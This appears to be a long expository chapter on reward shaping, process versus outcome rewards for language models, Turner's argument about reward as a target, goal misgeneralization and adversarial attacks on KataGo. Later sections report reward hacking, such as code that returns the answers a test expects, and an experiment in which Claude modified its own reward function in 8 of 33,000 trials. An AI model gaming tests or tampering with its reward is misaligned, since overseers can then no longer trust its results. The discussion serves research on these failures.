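Because a potential has the same effect as starting values, one that is too low in the wrong places can slow learning enormously without changing the optimal policy. If starting values are too high, every action the program tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to others. If they are too low, it may keep repeating an action that turned out slightly better than expected. In tasks where the program has to find a goal, low starting values can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. High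 starting values avoid this when actions have predictable results.

### Games with two players

Ng and colleagues' theorem covers a single learner in a fixed environment, such as a chess program whose opponent never changes how it plays. In self-play, the opponent is learning too, so the environment is not fixed.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi extended the theorem to games with any number of players. They replaced the optimal policy with the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. They proved that potential-based shaping preserves every equilibrium and creates no new ones. Each player can have its own potential, so White could receive shaping rewards for material and Black for king safety. Every potential must be 0 at the end of the game.

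In chess self-play, making Black's potential the negative of White's is convenient because the two sides' shaping rewards then add up to zero. A search like AlphaZero's can still reverse the sign of one player's estimate to get the other's.

Shaping that preserves the equilibria can still affect which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping changes how the players explore and can therefore change the policies they end up with. This can matter a great deal when players have to coordinate. It matters less in chess and Go, because one side's gain is the other's loss and so every equilibrium gives a player the same expected result.

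Grześ uses a coordination game with three endings, which pay both players 10, 9 or −10. The endings worth 10 and 9 can each be an equilibrium, and shaping might lead the players to either. The ending worth −10 cannot be an equilibrium, because the first player can avoid it with a different opening move. But if a designer gives that ending a potential of 25 and does not reset the potential to 0, both players receive 15 there and the ending becomes an equilibrium.

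### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the program learns, for example by using the program's own latest value estimates. The extra reward then depends on when the program visits each state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the program arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the optimal policies and the equilibria stay the same if the designer uses the potential each state had when the program arrived there. The proof uses the same cancelling sum, since the program gains an amount on entering a state and loses the same amount on leaving it.

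Suppose a chess program reaches a position with a potential of 0.3. The designer then raises the value of bishops, which would give that position a potential of 0.5, and the program's next position has a potential of 0.4 under the new value. Without a discount, the correct reward is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If the designer used the new potential for both positions, the reward would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and later rewards would not make up the 0.2 difference in the return.

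Devlin and Kudenko show that, with rewards of this form, a program can converge on a policy even if the potential never stops changing. Other researchers had assumed that the reward had to stop changing first. Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes, because a program receives its starting values only once and these cannot reflect changes that the designer makes later.

### How much shaping helps

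The theorem shows that shaping does not change which policies are best, but it does not guarantee that the program will learn faster or reach one of these policies in the time available. With a poor potential, the program may end training further from the best play than it would have without shaping.

In chess, subtracting the potential at the end of the game can mislead a program that has just started learning. If the program is 15 points ahead, with a potential of 1.5, checkmate gives a reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a quiet move gives 0. Mate is still best, because the program loses the 1.5 however the game ends. But until it has learned this, it may avoid mate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) recommends keeping the highest potential below the reward for the goal, so that reaching the goal always brings a positive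 reward.

A program that looks only a limited distance ahead doesn't get the full guarantee either. Over the next ten moves of an unfinished game, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(S₁₀) − Φ(S₀). A program that considers only these ten moves therefore aims for the largest lead in material ten moves from now, even if the opponent can checkmate it on the eleventh.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a much harder problem than a grid. They trained a simulated two-legged robot, with ten leg joints to control, to run at a given speed and turn at a given rate. The basic reward covered speed and turning, with penalties for jerky movements, excessive force and falling. They then added three rewards common in this field, for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.6 meters and moving the legs symmetrically.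 One version of the program received these rewards directly at every step, while another used them as potentials and received only the changes in their values.

Over ten training runs of each version, the program with potentials learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher basic reward. Its results also varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. With so few runs, a twofold difference in variance could easily be due to chance.

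The clearer advantage was that the potentials needed less tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each extra reward from one tenth to ten times its normal value. When direct rewards were large, the program learned to maximize them and ran less well. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful because a runner has to lean into turns. Results with potentials were much more consistent. The difference also showed in the robot's average height, which was 0.596 meters with direct rewards, almost exactly the height the designers had chosen, and 0.639 meters with potentials.

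Even this experiment did not meet the conditions of the theorem. The program discounted later rewards by 0.99 per step, but Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping rewards because it made learning unstable. A discount can reverse the sign of a shaping reward. If a program improves its potential from 50 to 50.4, it receives 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1, as though it had lost ground. Without the discount, it receives 0.4. The cost of this change is easy to calculate:

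Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The term in brackets is the proper shaping reward. The rest is an ordinary reward, equal to a hundredth of the potential at every step, which can change the best policy, though usually only a little.

Müller and Kudenko tried to avoid having to design a potential. They showed pairs of images of a simulated robot arm to a vision-language model, a program that processes both pictures and text, and asked which image was closer to a goal described in words, such as opening a microwave. They trained a network on the answers to score each image, and used the score as a potential between 0 and 0.9, set to 0 at the end of the episode. The task itself gave a reward of 1 for every step after the object had reached its goal position. As the network improved during training, they recalculated the shaping rewards for the experiences the learning program had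 stored.

The vision-language models were small and often wrong. Their answers were correct 75.3% of the time for the microwave and 59.4% for pressing a button, where always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. In the four tasks that included the button, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever order the images came in. The potentials nevertheless sped up learning in all five tasks where the answers were better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also tried using the scores directly as extra rewards, which interfered with learning in three of the five tasks, including pressing the button. These results come from only five training runs per method.

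In a separate test on opening a door, with 20 runs per setting, they replaced the model's answers with correct ones and deliberately reversed some of them. Learning improved when at least 60% of the answers were right. When most were wrong, the program tended to learn more slowly at first than it did without shaping. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential rewarded moving away from the goal, the program still learned the task. Because of the guarantee, bad advice only slowed learning, although a program with less training time might not have learned the task.

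Modern programs reuse stored experiences, train networks on their own estimates and rescale rewards as they learn. The original proofs did not cover these techniques. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward during training and examines when the guarantees still hold under such techniques. Researchers do not yet know how quickly a designer can change the reward without making learning unstable.

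## Final and step-by-step rewards for language models, in chess and in long tasks

A language model may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so its designers, like those of game programs, must choose whether to reward only the result or also progress along the way. An *outcome reward* is a terminal reward for the finished work, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. A *process reward* is an intermediate reward for a single step, such as a valid line of a proof.

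### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a large body of existing text. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with a model that has already learned a great deal from that text, whereas AlphaZero started from random play.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. The policy is the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens. When the model works alone, the next state is always the old text with the new token at the end. The model usually receives a single reward, when the response is complete.

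In each round of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a program scores them. The learning rule then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Many designers also penalize the model for drifting away from its starting point, so that it maximizes

E[r / c] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward and c is a constant that sets its weight. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the current policy π have moved from those of the original model π₀. The penalty helps keep the text fluent and prevent reward hacking.

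### Scoring attempts against each other

*Group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The model makes G attempts, which receive the rewards R₁ to R_G. The *advantage* of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The learning rule makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it limits how much a single update can change their probabilities.

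Suppose a model makes eight attempts and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If four of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. A success therefore has a larger effect when the model usually fails at the task.

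The mean reward is an estimate of the value of the starting state. GRPO gets this estimate by sampling, so it doesn't need a value network. But it doesn't estimate the value of later states, and with an outcome reward it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

### Language models trained on chess

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three small language models to choose chess moves. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The training data was 19,200 positions from puzzles on the chess website Lichess, each paired with the best move. The prompt described the position and listed the legal moves, and the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing one.

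The researchers compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 if the move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was a chess network's estimate of the probability of winning after the move, so a reasonable second-best move might earn 0.6. This network had learned from 15 billion moves evaluated by Stockfish and could solve 95.4% of Lichess puzzles. With either reward, the model could also earn 0.1 for putting its answer in the right format and 0.1 for writing in English.

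Each attempt ended after one move, so neither reward came from the result of a game. The language model received the sparse reward when its move matched a known solution. The dense reward was a chess network's estimate of the move's value. AlphaZero used this kind of estimate to guide its search, but here it was the reward itself. If the chess network overrates a move, more training will teach the language model to play it, because no game result corrects the estimate.

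The dense reward also differs from potential-based shaping, which would reward the change in the estimate and subtract it at the end. Rewarding the change alone would make no difference here, because all the attempts in a group start from the same position. Subtracting that position's value would lower all their rewards by the same amount and leave their advantages unchanged.

Hwang and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 other puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move. The dense reward usually gave better results, and the sparse reward failed completely for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama. One likely reason is that the sparse reward often gives every attempt the same score. A model that picked at random from 30 legal moves would miss the solution in all eight attempts 76% of the time. The estimated chances of winning would still show which of those wrong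 moves was least bad.

Even with the dense reward, accuracy levelled off at 25–30%. Chess programs with a rating of 1800 solve about 66.5% of these puzzles.

The researchers tested whether the models lacked examples of good reasoning by first training two of them on 1,000 solutions written by OpenAI's o3, a stronger model. The two models' explanations became more thorough, but their scores still levelled off at similar values during reinforcement learning, and Llama did worse than before. The original models also knew little about chess. None could correctly write down the position after one to five given moves, and the best model picked the better of two moves 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

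Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone may not make up for missing knowledge of the game. Their experiment supports this only for short training runs. Each model saw every position once and made eight attempts at it, about 150,000 moves in total, which is far less practice than AlphaZero had. AlphaZero's success shows that a system can learn chess from rewards despite a lack of knowledge, but a language model with this little practice and no search may not be able to.

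In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play complete games against each other and against simple chess programs. No model beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and a few lost to an opponent that moved at random. Some models gave their move in a format the system could not read, some chose illegal moves even when given the legal ones, and most chose weak moves. An ordinary chess program never makes the first two mistakes, because its code allows only legal moves.

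Liu and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, first on conversations about chess and on games from the competition, and then with GRPO. The rewards again came from an engine, Stockfish, which evaluated the model's moves one at a time. In their tests, Liu and colleagues counted a move as a "top move" if Stockfish ranked it among the best three. A reward for top moves would fall between Hwang's two rewards. It would accept good alternatives to the best move, but give a slightly inferior fourth choice the same reward as a blunder.

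When it received a list of legal moves, the trained model rose from near the bottom of the table to first place among models that do not reason at length before answering. This is weak evidence of the reward's effect, because the model had also learned from examples.

### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then teaches the model nothing. With an outcome reward and a success probability of p, the probability that all G attempts fail is

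(1 − p)^G

This gives the following share of groups without a success:

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

With a success rate of 1%, the model would need 69 attempts at each task to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Tasks can also become too easy to learn from, because a group in which every attempt succeeds is as uninformative as one in which every attempt fails. Self-play in Go avoids both problems.

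A designer can discard the uninformative groups and sample new ones, but this wastes most of the computing power when success is rare. Even when one attempt in a group succeeds, a failed attempt that came close gets the same negative advantage as one that achieved nothing.

Clay and colleagues tested how rare success affects learning by training models to produce a specific film quotation and rewarding only the complete quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. These models also differed in size, but the researchers found the same pattern when they changed the starting probability within a model. Versions trained beforehand to produce the quotation learned quickly, while versions trained to avoid it failed.

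They then used a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the quotation. They report that a model can use such a reward to learn responses that it almost never gave at first. However, designers can calculate the distance to the answer only if they already have the answer.

### Tev's progress reward

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, built long tasks with a known correct answer at every stage. In one task, the model has to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database. The researchers' code creates the correct data, then damages the files by duplicating some records, deleting others and changing labels. The model receives only the damaged files, but the scoring program can compare its work with the original data.

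They produced 1,170 such tasks in seven areas of computing and mathematics. The language model Qwen3.8-27B solved about 3% of them before training, so it would have learned little from final rewards alone.

After each turn, in which the model typically runs a command and reads the output, a program calculates the model's progress, Φ. It divides the task into checkable parts, such as a correct table of customers or correct monthly totals, and gives each part a score between 0 and 1. A part cannot score higher than any of the parts it depends on. Progress is the weighted sum of these capped scores:

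Φ(s) = Σ wᵥ · c̃ᵥ(s)

Here wᵥ is the weight of part v and c̃ᵥ is its capped score. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a task has three parts. The customer table has a weight of 0.3 and is fully correct, so it scores 1. The sales table has a weight of 0.3 and scores 0.5. The monthly totals have a weight of 0.4 and seem correct, but they depend on the sales table, so they score only 0.5. Progress is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65.

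The model receives a quarter of each change in progress, so it loses reward if it damages its earlier work. Progress starts at 0, and the changes add up to its final level. The total reward is therefore

R = 1[pass] + 0.25Φ(s_T)

where 1[pass] is 1 if the model submits work that passes the final test and 0 otherwise, and s_T is the final state of its files. An attempt that fails with a progress of 0.65 earns about 0.16, and a successful attempt earns 1.25. If the model completes the work but runs out of space before it submits, it earns 0.25.

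### Why the final potential stays

The changes in Φ look like potential-based shaping, but shaping leaves the best policies unchanged only if the potential returns to 0 at the end. Hu and colleagues deliberately break this rule. If they subtracted the 0.25Φ at the end, every failed attempt would again have a total reward of 0, and the model would learn nothing from a group of failures.

The reward therefore defines a different goal, which includes partial success. Every successful attempt still earns more than every failed one, but a model with a lower success rate can have a higher expected reward. Suppose one policy succeeds 30% of the time and makes no progress when it fails. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375. Another succeeds only 20% of the time, but its failed attempts reach an average progress of 0.9. It earns

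0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.43

Training would favor the second policy. Hu and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. A smaller weight on progress would lower this limit, to about 5 points for a weight of 0.05.

The small weight gives no protection within a group of failures, where progress is the only thing that distinguishes one attempt from another. If the progress score were easy to exploit, the model would learn the exploit. Hu and colleagues therefore require every task to pass a series of automatic checks before they use it:

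- The scoring program must give zero to 14 kinds of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copying the input.
- Progress must rise to 1 along a correct solution and fall when something destroys completed work.
- The progress score, the final test and the reference solutions must use separate code, so that an error in one doesn't carry over to the others.
- Two independently written solutions must produce identical files.

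These checks rule out the exploits that the designers thought of. The model may still find others.

### How much Tev's progress reward helped

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues recorded 192 attempts at versions of the database task, in 24 groups of eight. None passed the final test, so every group would have been useless with an outcome reward. The progress scores differed within every group.

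They then compared different rewards by training the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks. They tested it on 18 expert-written tasks from a separate benchmark, with five attempts at each:

| Reward during training | Average score | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once | Processor-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
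| Final result only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Result plus level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
| Result plus changes in progress | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

Training on the final result alone brought no improvement and used almost twice as much computing power per step. Both progress rewards raised the average score, which gives partial credit, as one would expect if the model had learned to make partial progress. The evidence that progress rewards help a model finish tasks is much weaker, since 11% of 18 tasks is two tasks and 6% is one.

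The third row shows the effect of rewarding the level of progress instead of changes in it. Once the model reached a good state, it could collect the reward again every turn. Its attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of space before it submitted anything.

Hu and colleagues also trained a model with 27 billion parameters. The share of attempts that solved a task rose from 12% to 16%, and the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from three to five. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training tasks.

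### ProCredit and the timing of progress

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define progress more simply, as the share of a task's acceptance tests that the current state passes. They trained Qwen3.5 models in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. In one task, the model has to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two others, labelled Gym and Work. Each of the three changes counts for a third of the progress.

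The total reward has the same form as Tev's, but with a weight of 0.5. A model that changes the wake-up alarm and turns off Gym but leaves Work unchanged earns 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.33, while one that does everything earns 1.5.

ProCredit also uses the timing of progress to assign credit within an attempt. For each turn, it calculates the reward still to come and compares it with the average over all turns in the group. In the attempt where the model forgets Work, the reward still to come is 0.33 when it reads the list of alarms, 0.33 when it changes the first one, 0.17 when it turns off Gym and 0 when it declares the task finished. The premature declaration therefore gets the least credit. Reading the list earns no reward of its own but gets credit for the progress that follows.

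Ma and colleagues compared this method with others that used only the result, and with a version of GRPO that added the final progress to the reward but gave every turn the same credit. These are the average shares of 168 test tasks that the models completed, over three training runs:

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.8% | 19.5% | 37.3% |
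| Result only, with GRPO | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Result only, best of four methods | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| Result plus final progress | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Result plus progress, credited turn by turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Adding final progress to the reward made GRPO slightly worse for the smallest model and slightly better for the other two. Crediting progress to the turn where it occurred helped all three. Its advantage over the best result-only method shrank from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest. Ma and colleagues explain that larger models fail less often, so the progress reward adds less information. Even the 4.1-point advantage is uncertain, because the result-only method's scores varied by more than that between training runs.

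Discounting had a larger effect than the progress reward. When the researchers multiplied later rewards by 0.95 per turn, the largest model's success rate fell from 78.7% to 65.1%. The discount favored short attempts, so the models learned to take fewer turns, and their performance fell most on tasks that needed many.

ProCredit's progress score can also reach 1 when the model would fail the task. The score leaves out tests that the initial state already passes, so that a model gets no credit for doing nothing. If one of those tests requires the model to leave other data alone, a model could delete that data and still reach a progress of 1. In Tev's tasks, progress reaches 1 only if the work would pass the final test.

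### Weighing outcome rewards against process rewards

Outcome rewards let a model choose its own method, and no one has to judge its steps. They can also work very well when the model sometimes succeeds. In AppWorld, GRPO raised the smallest model's success rate from 17.8% to 66.3% without any information about progress.

Process rewards used to come from a much less reliable source. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a *process reward model* on human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Other researchers replaced the human labels by completing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer was correct, which gives an estimate of the step's value. Both methods produce a learned reward model whose mistakes the model being trained can exploit, and Clay and colleagues describe the results of such reward models as mixed.

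A process reward can also draw training away from the task. Ma and colleagues cite experiments by Yu Wang in which a language model earned rewards for its predictions. The predictions improved, but the model's success rate did not.

Newer methods check steps with a program instead of a learned judge. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean identifies the first invalid step in a failed proof. Kim and Yun gave one reward to the steps before it and another to that step and everything after it, and combined these rewards with GRPO's outcome reward.

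With 64 attempts per problem, their method raised the share of problems that one model solved from 56.7% to 59.2% on the test set MiniF2F. On ProofNet, a harder set, the share stayed at about 19%. They report that rewarding steps worked better than training on outcomes alone in most of their settings. Lean can guarantee that a step is valid but not that it is useful, so a model could earn rewards for valid steps that don't help complete the proof.

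Outcome rewards also have weaknesses. A test of the final result can have loopholes, which is why Hu and colleagues tried their 14 kinds of cheating on the final test as well as on the progress score. A test that checks only the answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument.

Adding a process reward is most justified when a model almost never succeeds and a program can check its intermediate work. Most long tasks outside mathematics and software have no such program. Hu and colleagues had one because they created the correct data before they wrote the task, and Ma and colleagues had one because AppWorld's tasks came with tests. For a task such as writing a persuasive report, a designer would have to use a learned judge or reward only the final result.

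## What the trained player pursues

AlphaZero's designers rewarded only the result of the game. Training with that reward produced something different from it, a network that estimates the result and tends to choose certain moves. "It is trying to win" is one summary of the finished program's behavior, and other summaries can fit the same games. A spectator who had seen only AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie might have concluded that it was trying to win narrowly.

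### Reward in training and in play

AlphaZero uses the results of its games only during training. In a match, it receives no reward and its weights stay fixed, so winning one game does not change how it plays the next. It picks moves by searching for positions with a high predicted result.

Suppose the designers changed the reward after training, so that a loss earned +1. The network would still recommend winning moves, because its estimates would not have changed. It would begin to recommend losing moves only after enough further training.

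The separation is incomplete because AlphaZero's search uses the actual result wherever it reaches the end of a game, and this scoring is in effect a copy of the reward function. If the designers reversed that copy too, the program would immediately avoid delivering any checkmate its search found, while its network still steered it toward winning positions. In play, AlphaZero maximizes its own forecast of the result, and the reward function contributes to that forecast only where the search reaches the end of a game.

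### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents will not, in general, aim at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A chess program of this kind would rather receive its +1 reward without winning than win without receiving it.

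His argument starts from what reward does in the learning rule. In REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy directly, the program changes its weights θ after an action by

Δθ = αG∇log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, G is the return that followed the action, and the gradient is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The return only scales the change, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. The network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent it.

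Turner imagines a robot that puts away trash while a person presses a button to reward it. When a can lands in the bin and the person presses the button, the update strengthens the parts of the network that led to that, such as those that recognize cans and move the gripper. The update can't strengthen computations about the button if the network wasn't doing any.

Turner argues that although training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, those policies need not aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it.

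Researchers have also proved that some learning methods find the policy with the highest return. The proofs typically assume that the program tries every action in every state. A robot that did so would eventually press its own button and learn that this brings reward, but it would probably destroy itself first, so the proofs have little bearing on real robots. Turner also expects a robot that already steers toward tidy rooms to leave the button alone if it can foresee that pressing it would lead it to put away less trash.

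That last step assumes that the robot acquires a goal about trash before it learns about the button. Turner said he held his model weakly, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods like REINFORCE, which do not plan ahead. The essay therefore does not cover AlphaZero, because AlphaZero plans ahead.

### Where the disagreement lies

Many researchers who say that an agent maximizes reward mean only that the learning algorithm selects for reward. A commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests that reward can be the target of training without being the target of the resulting policy. Biologists use a similar shorthand when they say that evolution optimizes reproductive success, without meaning that animals think about it.

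This reply settles part of the dispute, but what an algorithm selects for during training does not establish how the trained agent will behave in situations unlike its training. Turner describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented trained agents as maximizing reward even in such situations, though Turner says Bengio later seemed to soften this view.

Steven Byrnes, whom Turner quotes as an earlier critic of loose talk about reward, describes agents that come closer to pursuing reward itself. Such an agent learns a model that predicts reward, and its planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward. A separate process keeps correcting the model using the rewards the agent actually receives. At any moment the planner pursues whatever the current model predicts will bring high reward, but the planner and the correcting process together form a system that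 maximizes reward.

Suppose the trash robot works this way, and a person has pressed the button whenever a can landed in the bin and at no other time. If the robot's model attributes the reward to binning the can, it predicts a reward of 1 for binning a can and 0 for pressing the button itself. If the model attributes the reward to the button, it predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the button even when no can has been binned. Both models fit everything the robot has experienced, but they lead to different plans once it can reach the button. Byrnes thinks the robot could learn either model by default, and notes that some people are hedonists and others are not.

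Both sides accept the learning rule and agree that training selects for high reward. They disagree about what a capable agent will do when reward is separated from the things that used to accompany it. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern expects reward to be the target for a broad range of algorithms, whereas Turner thinks this happens only under narrow conditions.

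On his website, turntrout, Turner withdrew one of his arguments in December 2025. He had reasoned that an agent has not yet learned about reward early in training, so it acquires other aims first. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong only if a trained system chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and tried to influence the signal itself.

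### Goal misgeneralization

Turner's red object illustrates *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues something that accompanied the reward during training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the program earned its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

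The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only reaching the coin. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so every update that made the program better at reaching one made it better at reaching the other. Moving the coin around during training would separate the two, but a designer can do this only for the correlations he or she has thought of.

For language models, one of the things that accompany success is the reward signal itself, and there is little evidence about whether they pursue it. Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that tried to gradually lead the language model Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a general tendency to tamper with reward, but a model might still pursue reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects to score best.

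Reward hacking also doesn't show whether a model is pursuing reward. A model that writes code that just returns the answers a test expects may be aiming at the reward or at passing the test for its own sake, and the code would be the same in either case. As Turner points out, even a model's written statement that it wants a higher reward could be a loose way of saying that it wants to do well.

### Opponents that beat KataGo

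A similar-looking failure occurs in Go. KataGo is rewarded mainly for winning, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that played Go badly and still beat it nearly every time.

KataGo's opponent started as a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It faced weak early versions of KataGo first and stronger ones as it improved.

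The first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second opponent, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also works against KataGo without the restriction on passing. These are its results in that setting, using 600 simulations per move itself:

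| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 simulations are enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Because the last figure comes from only 50 games, it could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction, but the opponent clearly wins more often than it loses.

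The opponent was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough that one of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

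### Later defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 simulations. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

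In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense after more training, along with two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge the safety of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups.

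They trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defense | Attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
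| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defenses partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to opponents it had already met, and the separately trained opponent almost never beat it at 4,096 simulations. But no defense stopped every new attack. Training the separately trained opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Human players find the variations on the ring attack about equally easy to handle.

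The transformer failed too, so the convolutional network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which both sides have the same blind spots.

### Telling a faulty estimate from a different goal

KataGo's forecasts suggest that it was pursuing a win even in the games it lost, whereas the CoinRun program pursued the end of the level. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a lost game, and that the forecast often collapsed only one move before the capture. A program that pursued rings instead of wins could have built the same ring while correctly predicting that it would lose.

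The effect of search also suggests that KataGo pursues winning. When it searches longer, it examines more of the consequences of its moves and loses less often. If it were pursuing something else, a longer search would have helped it achieve that instead. The small weight that KataGo gives to the score does not explain the losses either, because a player that loses a large group loses points as well as the game.

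Retraining is a poor test of what a program pursues. KataGo resists a particular attack after practicing against it, but the CoinRun program would also improve if its designers moved the coin during training. A better test would make the two candidate goals visible and put them in conflict. For CoinRun, the coin could lie one step to the left, with the end of the level to the right. For KataGo, it could be a position where one move saves the ring and wins, another loses the ring and the game, and the search is deep enough to reach both outcomes. If a program still chose the losing move, it would be hard to describe it as trying to win.

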